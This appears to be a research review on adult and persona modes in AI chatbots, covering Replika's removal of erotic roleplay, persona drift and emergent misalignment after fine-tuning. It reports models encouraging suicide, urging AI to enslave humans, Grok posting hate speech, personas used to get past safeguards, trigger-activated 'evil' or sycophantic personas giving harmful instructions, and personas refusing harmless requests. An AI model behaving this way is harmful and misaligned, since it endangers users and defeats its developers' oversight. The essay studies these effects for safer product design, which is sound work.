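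One post in 13 was mainly about sexual roleplay, but the share of companion users who have sexual chats could be higher. Each post received a single topic, so a post about a happy marriage to a chatbot counted as romance even if the marriage involved a lot of sex. Fabes found the posts by searching for phrases such as "soulmate" and "I love," which favors affectionate ones. Some communities prohibit explicit material, and people may not want to describe their sex lives to strangers. A complaint that a new filter had ruined a sex scene might have been counted under company policy, and an erotic adventure under storytelling, rather than among the 970 posts about sexual roleplay. Fabes therefore claims only that people rarely make sexual roleplay the main subject of a post. To learn how often they engage in it, researchers would need chat logs or a confidential survey of a representative sample.

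The posts are somewhat better evidence about mood. Of all the posts about the writer's own chatbot, 33 percent expressed positive emotion, 18 percent negative and 16 percent a mixture. The 73 sexual posts were more evenly divided, with 27 percent positive and 23 percent negative, but that is too few posts to support a firm conclusion. People whose chatbot romances went badly may also have stopped posting, so the larger share of positive posts doesn't establish that companions make people happy.

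Users who complain about sexual content itself often hadn't asked for it. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika's user reviews, describes uninvited advances and reviewers who thought the chatbot's affection was meant to sell them the paid plan. Some Character.AI users were upset when a harmless scene turned sexual, and one warned others about a chatbot's account of sexual coercion. Far more of the posters Kieserman and colleagues studied were frustrated by too little sexual content, for example when filters interrupted a kiss or a cuddle. A switch that reliably kept sexual content off until an adult turned it on would serve both groups, which is a modest point in favor of a labeled mode.

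### What happened when Replika withdrew erotic roleplay

The best evidence on adults who had already opted in comes from Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023. Paying users had been able to flirt and have explicit text exchanges with their companions. After Italy's data protection authority intervened on February 3, Replika removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning users. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject." Users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. On March 24, the company let users who had joined before February 1, but not newer users, return to their earlier companion with erotic roleplay restored.

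De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts in Replika's Reddit communities from before and after the removal. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The researchers also checked for a seasonal effect. Between the month before February 3 and the month after, the negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023, whereas it had fallen slightly over the same weeks of 2022. It also fell after another Replika update that June. These comparisons are fairly convincing evidence that the removal caused the increase in negative posts, even without random assignment. They don't show how many users suffered, or for how long, since users who weren't upset had little reason to post.

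Surveys by the same researchers help explain the reaction. In one, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated themselves closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. In another, 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. Both groups came from fan communities, and Replika's chief executive helped recruit the second, so these were probably among the most devoted users, and their attachment doesn't show how the average customer feels.

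When the company removed sexual content, companions' personalities seemed to change as well. Free users, who had never had erotic roleplay, complained about this too, and Replika's chief executive later conceded to users that "gone was your unique relationship," in a statement that Fabes quotes. An abrupt refusal from a partner who was willing the day before is also a rejection, whatever the subject. Users therefore lost sex and affection together, and we can't tell from their posts how much of the grief was over each.

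An earlier incident suggests that sex wasn't essential to this grief. In December 2020, a Replika update erased users' history with their companions. According to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), a study of the Replika forum, users grieved the loss rather than treating it as an inconvenience. This evidence is weaker because the study lacks the kind of comparison De Freitas and colleagues made. But it fits their explanation that users mourn when the companion no longer seems to be the same individual.

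This matters for a company deciding whether to offer a mode as an experiment. People would probably be annoyed to lose a setting that writes explicit stories, but losing a romantic companion could hurt them, and the harm would fall on the customers who had trusted the product most. A company has a good reason not to launch a romantic companion if it isn't confident it can keep the companion running with roughly the same character.

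### Where people go when a company says no

Defenders of permissive modes argue that strict limits send people somewhere worse. Kieserman and colleagues cautiously suggest that if Character.AI restricted its chatbots heavily, users "may turn to alternative, less regulated platforms." They infer this from the strong demand for intimate roleplay and from complaints about filters. They didn't track anyone who left or compare how people fared on different sites. The posts they studied show users staying and trading tips for getting past the filters, so strict limits can also fail without driving people away.

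More direct evidence of migration comes from China, where several companies restricted or retired user-created companions as new national rules took effect in July 2026. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 posts on the social network RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some people copied their companion's description, conversations and pictures to another service. Others rebuilt theirs by connecting to a model directly or running one on their own equipment. The researchers chose posts for variety, so they can't estimate how many users moved. The companies also withdrew whole characters, not just sexual content.

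Even so, the study makes it plausible that people will move elsewhere. Some of the alternatives offer less protection in at least one respect, because no company can notice a crisis when a person runs a model at home. Whether users end up worse off overall is still unknown, because the study did not measure their wellbeing before and after they moved.

Users who moved were often disappointed because the new service had their old conversations but not the same companion. Some kept their original accounts, hoping it would return. This suggests that the argument that users will just go elsewhere is stronger for erotica than for companionship. One careful company's refusal to write an explicit story may achieve little, since users can get one from any site that allows it. A particular character is harder to replace, so someone attached to it is more likely to stay, wait or grieve.

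## How a mode is switched on and what a prompted persona changes

A company can build a permissive mode in several parts of its product, and its choice affects what changes besides the norm the user wanted to relax. The cheapest method is to describe the persona in the system prompt without changing the model's weights. Researchers who have tested many such personas find that a persona can make a model more likely to answer harmful questions unrelated to it, and that the persona tends to fade as the conversation gets longer.

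### One request, from account to memory

Suppose a 34-year-old woman picks a flirtatious persona in a chatbot app and asks it for an explicit scene between two characters she invented. The app would typically first check her account to see whether she counts as an adult and has paid for the feature. ChatGPT already sorts accounts by age. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began in August 2026 to move every user it could detect as under 18 to a version that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. In an app built this way, a detected teenager's request would not reach the flirtatious persona.

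The app then looks up which mode she has selected. A selection can cover one chat or the whole account. In ChatGPT, a new personality applies to all chats, including existing ones, according to an OpenAI help page. This is convenient for a style preset but would be a poor arrangement for a sexual persona, which could appear in a chat she had opened to draft a letter to her landlord. OpenAI partly avoids the problem by letting the task take priority, so a user who has chosen the cynical personality can still get a normal résumé.

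Next, the app assembles the text that the model will read. This usually includes the company's general rules, the description of the persona, her custom instructions, things the app remembers about her, the conversation so far and her new message. Grok's personas rely on such descriptions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for Ani, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist," among others. The conspiracist's prompt gave the model a voice and a set of opinions, along with an instruction to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions.

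The model then writes its reply or refuses. Its training can lead it to refuse a request that the persona's description allows, or to grant one that the description forbids. Many products also run the reply through a filter, often a second model that classifies text as acceptable or not, and withhold the reply if it fails. A refusal and a blocked reply can look alike to the user, but a company that wants to permit explicit scenes has to address both the model's refusals and the filter's blocks.

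Finally, the app may save details from the exchange, for instance that she likes slow romances or wants the chatbot to call her "darling." It adds those notes to the model's input next time, possibly in a chat where she isn't using the persona.

### Four ways to build a mode

A persona in the system prompt costs very little. Someone writes a few paragraphs, the app adds them whenever the mode is on, and the company pays for the model to read slightly more text with each message. The company can also correct a bad persona within minutes. The persona doesn't change the model itself, so it has no direct effect on a separate chat where the app leaves the description out. But if the user turns the persona off partway through a chat, its earlier replies remain in the conversation, and the model may keep imitating them.

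A few words in a prompt can also change a model's behavior far more than their author intended. In July 2025, Grok's account on X posted replies containing Nazi references, in some cases without any prompting. In a later explanation from the account, quoted by Willison (2025), the Grok team said it had experimented with the prompt and blamed three instructions, which told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. These read like instructions about tone, but by the team's account they led Grok to ignore its core values and reinforce whatever leanings a user had shown, including hate speech. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that the team traced the change to a July 7 code update, which it has since removed. Nobody had selected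 a persona, but a selectable persona consists of the same kind of instruction.

A prompted mode's habits can also spread to responses without the prompt if the company trains the model to perform that mode. ChatGPT used to offer a Nerdy personality, and OpenAI rewarded the model in training for playing it well. The reward happened to favor metaphors about goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of all goblin mentions. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* puts the increase in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 at 3,881 percent for Nerdy and 64 percent for the default personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and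 it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Goblin mentions are harmless, but a habit of flirting could presumably spread in the same way to users who had never asked for it.

Changing the threshold of an output filter also takes little work for a company that already runs one. Suppose the filter scores each reply from 0 to 1 for sexual content and normally blocks anything above 0.3. An adult mode could raise that limit to 0.9 for verified adults and leave it unchanged for everyone else. This isolates the mode well because neither the model nor its instructions change. But a relaxed filter can only let through what the model writes, and OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. A higher threshold can also let through the wrong material if a single score covers both a scene between adults and content that no setting may allow. The company therefore needs separate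 filters for its hard limits, and mistakes by those filters will matter more once the model routinely writes about sex.

A third option is to train a small set of extra weights and load them alongside the main model only when the mode is on. Neeko, a 2024 role-playing system, uses this technique, called LoRA, to let one model play several characters. The company has to collect suitable examples, pay for training and testing, and probably repeat the work when it replaces the main model. The persona then depends less on a description that the model may lose track of. Default chats stay the same as long as the app never loads the extra weights for the wrong account. The main danger is how the model behaves while the mode is on, because training on narrow material can change its behavior well beyond that material.

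Running a separate model costs the most, because the company has to train, test and update two systems. It also separates the modes most completely, since engineers can train one model on erotica without changing the other's weights. The likely weak points are maintenance and handovers. If engineers teach the default assistant to respond better to suicidal users, the adult model doesn't improve until someone repeats the work. When a user of the adult model mentions suicide, the app must either let that model respond or pass the conversation to the default one, and the sudden change of voice could feel like a rejection. The separation also fails if the company later trains the default assistant on the adult model's replies. OpenAI thinks reusing a model's own output as training data helped the goblins spread.

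### When memory carries the persona over

Shared memory can undo any of these separations. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini generally store memories as text and insert them into the system prompt of later conversations, as Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PersistBench*. A note that the user likes to be called "darling" therefore appears alongside the company's own instructions, and the ordinary assistant may call her that while helping with a tax form.

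Pulipaka and colleagues tested how often models use memories where they don't belong. They built 200 cases, each combining a question with a list of remembered facts, some from an unrelated part of the user's life, such as an intimate relationship. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53 percent. This doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that would make models fail and kept the ones that did. The memories were also facts about users, not traces of a persona. Still, a model that brings up a user's love life in an unrelated answer may well carry over the habits of a romantic persona too.

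Sorting the memories helps only a little. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped them by area of life before giving them to seven models, and their best format reduced this leakage by 8.8 percent on average. Withholding the memories should be more reliable, and ChatGPT has features that do so to different degrees. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat creates no memories, and the user can choose to start it without the existing ones. A locked chat can draw on regular memory, but new messages in it don't affect regular chats unless the user permanently unlocks it. Project-only memory blocks the exchange of memories between a project and outside chats in both directions.

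An adult mode could use one of these arrangements automatically. A user who has to set one up herself may discover too late that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. A saved preference for serious answers may also tone down a personality the user chose later.

But complete separation would be a mistake. If someone tells a romantic persona at night that she wants to die, the default assistant should probably take that into account the next morning. OpenAI already makes a similar exception, since ChatGPT can still use limited context for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations when memory is off.

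### Distance from the assistant

A persona that lets a model flirt might also affect whether it will help someone plan a cyberattack, even though the two seem unrelated. One possible explanation is that models represent "being the usual assistant" as a broad quality, and a persona moves them away from it.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies this idea in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues had the models play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle. For each role, they wrote five descriptions, asked the same 240 questions, and averaged the activations to find the role's position. They did the same for each model acting as itself.

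The roles differed mainly along one dimension, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants toward one end and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters toward the other. The default assistant was almost at the far end, on the consultants' side. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default assistant, so a model's position along it indicates how assistant-like its character is at that moment. They found nearly the same pattern in a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant, which suggests that the model learned it from ordinary text.

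Many permissive personas are probably unlike the default assistant by design. The traits least like the default included "sarcastic", "irreverent" and "flippant" in Llama, and "romantic" in Gemma.

To test whether distance from the assistant matters for safety, the researchers opened conversations with Qwen by asking it to play one of the 275 roles and answer one of 10 unrelated questions. They followed each of the 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, for about 1.2 million replies. The further the model was from the assistant in its opening reply, the more often it gave a harmful answer afterward (correlation between 0.39 and 0.52). Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end.

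A correlation of that size means distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation, so other things matter more. One is the character itself. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that leaving the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not certain. A kind flirt may therefore be much safer than a cruel one that is equally unlike the default, and a company would have to test both to know.

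The researchers also moved the models along the axis directly with steering vectors, the technique Kirk and colleagues used to make a chatbot warmer. They tried this on prompts that assign a persona to get around a model's safeguards. Steering the models toward the assistant made harmful answers less common, and steering them away made those answers slightly more common. A model's position on the axis therefore seems to be part of what causes harmful answers.

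Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, also found that a persona's content matters. They gave four models personality descriptions of about 50 words and counted the unsafe answers to roughly 380 test requests. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 8B gave an unsafe answer 3.3 percent of the time. Averaged over all the personas, the rate was 17 percent for Llama and 25 to 32 percent for the other three models. Those averages include deliberately manipulative and narcissistic characters, so they overstate the risk of a friendly preset. With a conscientious, agreeable persona, Llama's rate was 3.8 percent.

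The personas that were riskiest on one model were mostly the riskiest on the others, which should help a company rule out risky personas early. Adding five harmless sample conversations to the prompt cut unsafe answers sharply on Llama and Gemma, but only modestly on two Qwen models. A prompt can also make a model stricter. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attack prompts from 53 to 71 percent.

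But Li and colleagues' rankings hold only for personas written as prompts. When they produced the same personalities with steering vectors, the conscientious, agreeable persona became the most dangerous on Llama, giving unsafe answers in 82 percent of cases. A company therefore has to test a persona in the form users will get.

### How personas change during a conversation

A model can drift from its default assistant persona even if nobody has given it another one. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models tested stayed close to their default when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The messages that moved them furthest included emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice, both common in conversations with AI companions. In one conversation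 with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a floor on the axis. At a given layer, they replace the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where *v* is the direction of the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it and *τ* is the floor. Above the floor nothing changes. Below it, the formula adds just enough of *v* to bring the model back up. With the floor near the default assistant's typical position, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60 percent, without hurting the models on tests of math, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The method is awkward for a permissive mode, because a floor that high would probably hold back the persona that the user picked. A lower floor would leave more room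 for the character and give less protection.

Prompted personas mostly drift back toward the default as a conversation goes on. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the sitcom boss Michael Scott, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut. The safety test contained 450 questions, some unsafe and others that only sound unsafe, such as how to kill (stop) a Python script.

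At the start, models with a persona complied with more of the harmful requests than the same models without one, but they also refused more of the harmless ones. The persona made them worse at telling the two apart, so it was a poor choice for a user who wanted fewer refusals.

The extra compliance may be less alarming than it sounds. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declined to answer, so a character who dodged a question with a joke counted as complying. In one example, the Michael Scott persona took a question about attacking a politician to be about exposing the politician's faults. The prompt also instructed the models never to reveal that they were AI, even if asked directly. A careful company would leave that instruction out, and its persona might then interfere less with the model's judgment.

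As the conversations continued, the models sounded less like their characters and refused more of the unsafe requests, approaching their default behavior. When users asked for everyday help such as recipes and travel plans, the characters had weakened noticeably by the seventh round and never recovered. They lasted much longer in interviews about their own lives, but the models became more likely to refuse harmless requests during those interviews. By the end of one, a model playing a sarcastic teenager wouldn't give out Minnie Mouse's address. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the persona's description loses influence as the conversation grows. Larger models stayed in character better and differed less from their defaults on the safety test, so the strongest current models may do better still. However, the gaps remained even in the largest models tested.

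Simple styles fade too. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (June 2026), Reani, Zhang and Tian tested whether a model would stay sarcastic, or cold and machine-like, for 100 turns. They ran the same 100 scripted conversations through three models with each persona and with none, and an AI judge scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales. The scales for sarcasm measured how harmful, upsetting and inappropriate the replies seemed, and those for coldness measured empathy and humanlike presentation. The table gives the average distance between each persona's scores and the same model's default, early and late in the conversation.

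| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |

DeepSeek and GPT lost more than half their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. The cold persona became warmer on every model. Both personas faded more than twice as much in conversations about medicine, finance or mental health as in those about entertainment. Reani and colleagues find it understandable that a company's training would soften an abusive tone, but they object to the loss of coldness because someone may have good reasons to want an adviser that doesn't act like a friend. The objection seems fair, especially given Kirk and colleagues' evidence that warmth increases attachment.

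Gemini kept to its personas consistently, but in a separate test with a deliberately harmful persona, it also complied in all 100 trials. GPT refused or overrode that persona every time, and DeepSeek's service blocked every attempt. This suggests that a model that follows personas consistently may also follow harmful ones, but the test covered only three older models and repeated a single message about mental health. In the main experiment, an AI wrote the users' side of the conversations, and the software dropped older messages as the conversations grew, so a product that handles long chats differently might get different results.

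The return to default does not necessarily contradict the drift that Lu and colleagues saw. They studied ordinary assistants in emotional conversations and measured internal activations, whereas the other two studies followed personas imposed by a prompt and measured the style and content of replies. A companion might have both problems, gradually losing the voice that the user chose while also becoming a less careful assistant.

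### What this means for a mode that is only a prompt

Early in a conversation, when most use takes place, a mode that consists only of a prompt may loosen more than its maker intended. Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that their 100-round dialogues were longer than 99.99 percent of those in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Most people would therefore use a persona when its effect is strongest and the model is worst at judging harmful requests. OpenAI tells users that changing ChatGPT's personality doesn't change the safety rules it follows. Even so, the model may follow those rules more reliably in some personalities than in others, and the company can find out only by testing every one.

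The same mode may weaken later in a conversation. This will hardly bother someone who wanted a sarcastic cooking assistant, but a person who has kept up one conversation with a companion for months may mind a great deal if it starts to sound like a generic assistant, as the reaction to Replika's changes suggests.

Making the persona last could prolong the safety problem. A company could, for example, repeat the persona's description every few turns to maintain it through a long conversation. But in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, the models became safer as their personas wore off, so maintaining the persona might keep a model less safe. The company should therefore repeat the limits along with the description, and check how the model handles harmful and harmless requests after a hundred rounds as well as after one.

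## Whether training a permissive mode changes the model's wider character

A company that finds a prompted persona too unreliable can train a model to behave that way instead, but training may change weights that also serve people who never turn the mode on. Researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. If training a model to swear or write sex scenes had the same effect, it could make the assistant worse for someone who only wants help with a tax form.

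### Insecure code and the toxic persona

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The answers never mentioned the hole, and the users hadn't asked for one. When the researchers asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans, acted deceptively or gave malicious advice. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict this result.

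Betley and colleagues ran two control experiments that are especially relevant to permissive modes. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the problem. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed normal in the standard tests if the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. The code was equally insecure whether or not the user had asked for it, but only the unrequested version implied that its writer was betraying someone. This is encouraging for permissive modes, since an adult who turns one on has asked for what it does.

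Later in 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They reproduced the effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A copy of GPT-4o trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one to see what it did. The feature with the largest effect was most active, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona." Strengthening it made an unmodified GPT-4o misbehave, and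 weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

Wang and colleagues think a model learns to imitate many kinds of people from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whichever of those characters would give such answers, and the model also picks up that character's other habits. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests a useful rule of thumb, which is to ask what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

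Some of the other influential features related to sarcasm, and they were most active in real chats when users told a model to be a sarcastic assistant. This doesn't mean a sarcastic preset is dangerous, because the researchers were searching for features that produce bad behavior, and sarcastic writing is full of bad advice that nobody means. But it does suggest that a company should check whether a model trained to be sarcastic still gives sincere advice when someone needs it.

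The damage was easy to undo, at least by the usual tests. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to roughly zero. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead, which had nothing to do with code, reduced the score to 0.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tested an extreme case of a permissive mode, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI keeps for internal evaluations and had trained to answer every request, with no examples of refusal. Before any further training, it scored 7 percent for misalignment because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly malicious. Fine-tuning it on harmless answers written by people made it suggest suicide more often. So a company that removes all refusals may also lose some protective behavior, even if the model seems fine on most subjects.

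### Profanity, excrement and unpopular tastes

Swearing usually doesn't hurt people, unlike insecure code and bad medical advice. The best test of a change in tone alone is reported in a forum post, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, by a researcher who writes as megasilverfist. The researcher had one model answer questions about random Wikipedia topics and another rewrite the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then screened out rewrites that insulted the reader, disparaged a people or place, or added speculation. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the roughly 2,000 remaining rewrites and another copy on the clean answers, then asked both copies the questions from the insecure-code experiment.

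The AI judge gave low marks to replies that were rude but harmless, and it remained biased even after the researcher told it to ignore profanity. So the researcher read the 75 replies that the judge had rated worst from a larger set, and found 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. Because these were the worst-rated replies, 10 in 75 is not the model's overall rate of misalignment. The copy trained on clean answers produced no malicious replies.

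The profane model also misbehaved differently from the insecure-code model, which tends to be cartoonishly evil. The profane model mostly resembled a person who swears a lot. It crudely told a bored user to say what the problem was so that it could help. When offered one wish, it demanded help finding a woman who had left it, and described her in degrading sexual terms. The training data had been screened, so it should not have taught the model to do this. The researcher thinks the results fit OpenAI's explanation, except that the model took on a different character from the toxic persona. If so, a company that trains a model to be a foul-mouthed running coach may also get some of the attitudes that often accompany foul language in the text models learn from, and would have to train against them separately.

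Training a model to express unpopular aesthetic tastes can have a similar effect. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Woodruff observed that misaligned models tend to like art and music that most people don't. To test the reverse, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 15.9 percent of the standard questions, on average. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, caused notably less misalignment. Unpopular tastes still had the effect when the answers were mild and included long explanations, and the results replicated on a second model, Qwen2.5 32B.

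One experiment of this kind trained a model on harmless answers about excrement, such as a suggestion that a farmer spread manure to improve crops. The first version was an afternoon's work on GPT-4.1 nano, posted on a forum. A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions produced fewer harmful replies than the model trained on the excrement answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with only 200 examples, and 4.52 percent of the model's coherent replies were misaligned. They also repeated Woodruff's experiment on the same model with 5,000 examples and got 5.88 percent, well below the rate for GPT-4.1.

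These are small experiments on models that are now old, and the original versions of all three appeared only as forum posts. The standard test has just eight questions, and several invite harmful answers, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. A rate of 5 percent on such questions doesn't mean that one in twenty ordinary users would get a harmful answer. I trust the direction of these results more than their size.

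### Erotica

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on ordinary erotica and then measures its behavior in other contexts. The researcher who studied profanity had meant to start with sexually explicit content, but many of the most promising models didn't refuse such requests reliably enough for the experiment. A later post, *megasilverfist's shortform*, still described a comparison of profanity with sexual content only as a plan. OpenAI's reported trouble with scenes of bestiality and incest is weak evidence of a wider change, because the models may have learned those scenes directly from their training data.

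A sex scene that an adult requested resembles the insecure code that a teacher requested, and training on that code did little harm in the standard tests. The more worrying experiments involved swearing, unpopular tastes and excrement that no user had requested, so they may exaggerate the danger of a mode that people choose. A commenter on Woodruff's post proposed a test in which users explicitly ask the model for an unpopular taste. If the misalignment disappeared, that would suggest the request makes the difference.

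One reason for concern is that companies have trained most assistants to decline erotica, so a model may associate writing it with a chatbot that is breaking its rules. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature responds strongly to prompts that try to use a persona to get around a model's safeguards. The kind of erotica probably matters too. Wang and colleagues describe the feature as representing toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships, and the popular Character.AI characters that Kieserman and colleagues studied included many captors and abusers. Training on stories about such characters might strengthen the feature more than training on affectionate scenes between equals, but nobody seems to have tested this.

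### Whether a company can wall off a mode

Even if erotica changes a model's character, the change might be confined to the mode. Su, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a character change can be confined in this way, using what they call a persona switch (*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, 2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to take on a bad character only when a trigger, such as the words "persona: evil," came before the user's question. For each of three traits (evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up), they used 500 examples with the trigger and the bad character's answer, and 500 with the same questions but no trigger and a normal answer.

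The models showed the trait strongly when the trigger was present, but otherwise they behaved almost as they had before training and still refused 92 to 97 percent of harmful requests. A company could presumably train a flirtatious character the same way, and 1,000 examples is very little data.

The results were much worse with the switch on. Su and colleagues combined the trigger with requests worded to suit the character, and counted how often the models gave usable harmful instructions. The evil character did so 89 percent of the time on Llama and 95 percent on Qwen. The sycophantic character, which had learned only to flatter and agree with users, is more relevant to companions. It gave harmful instructions 58 percent of the time on Llama and 44 percent on Qwen. A devoted companion that never contradicts its user might have the same weakness, so keeping the mode behind a switch protects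 other customers but doesn't make the mode itself safe.

The normal examples were probably essential. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn a narrow bad task without becoming broadly misaligned, but that broad misalignment is more stable and more efficient to learn. If a company trains only on its persona's replies, little in the training keeps the change narrow. The company also can't assume that using fewer extra weights will limit the damage. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, varied the number of extra weights over a wide range and found the most misalignment at an intermediate number.

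### When the cues come back

Su and colleagues compared prompts that had the trigger with prompts that lacked it. Real conversations also contain prompts that resemble the trigger without matching it, and the separation between modes tends to fail on these. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied several popular ways of preventing emergent misalignment and found that each could produce a model that passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data.

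In their simplest example, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80 percent were normal and 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions that weren't about recipes, but only when the questions had some connection to the sea. Asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7 percent of the time, compared with never for a road trip.

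When GPT-4o was trained on a mix of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary chats, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in the standard test, but 22.3 percent of the time when instructed to format each answer as Python code. The original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time without a coding cue and 65 percent of the time when the prompts evoked coding.

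Work by Dubiński and colleagues complicates OpenAI's finding that a little retraining fixes the problem. They retrained an insecure-code model on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats, far more than the 120 examples that Wang and colleagues had needed. The model then looked normal in the standard test but still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time with the coding cue. Retraining clearly helped, but even this small rate would matter in a product with millions of users, particularly if the cue were common.

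Inoculation prompting is the technique closest to a permissive mode. The developer adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behavior seem requested, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Anthropic has used this technique in training Claude. A company that trains a persona with the persona's prompt in place does nearly the same thing, except that it uses the prompt again whenever the mode is on.

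Dubiński and colleagues tried inoculation on data that trains GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question asks for a particular answer format. During training they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." When tested without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, even when a question asked for the format, but they did so nearly every time when it was included. Other prompts also triggered the persona, including one that told the models to be funny when roleplaying and one that told them *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs. With the prompt about being funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90 percent of the time.

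The effect of the opposite instruction should worry anyone who plans to keep a romantic persona out of the default assistant by telling the assistant not to flirt, because the word "flirt" could in principle act as a cue. In another of their experiments, models inoculated against insecure code showed especially high rates of misalignment when instructed to tell it like it is and not fear offending the politically correct. The same instruction had no such effect on an unmodified GPT-4.1. The Grok team blamed a similar instruction for Grok's troubles in July 2025.

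These results support separating a mode from the default, because models do learn to attach behavior to a context. A company that trains a persona under a distinctive prompt can probably keep its effects from most users who never see that prompt. But the separation is hard to verify, because a test that leaves out the context will miss whatever the model has attached to it. With an adult mode, the company at least knows what it trained on and can guess many of the cues, such as pet names, requests for help with a love scene in a novel, and remembered notes about the user's romantic tastes. Unlike a strange trigger phrase, these all turn up in ordinary chats.

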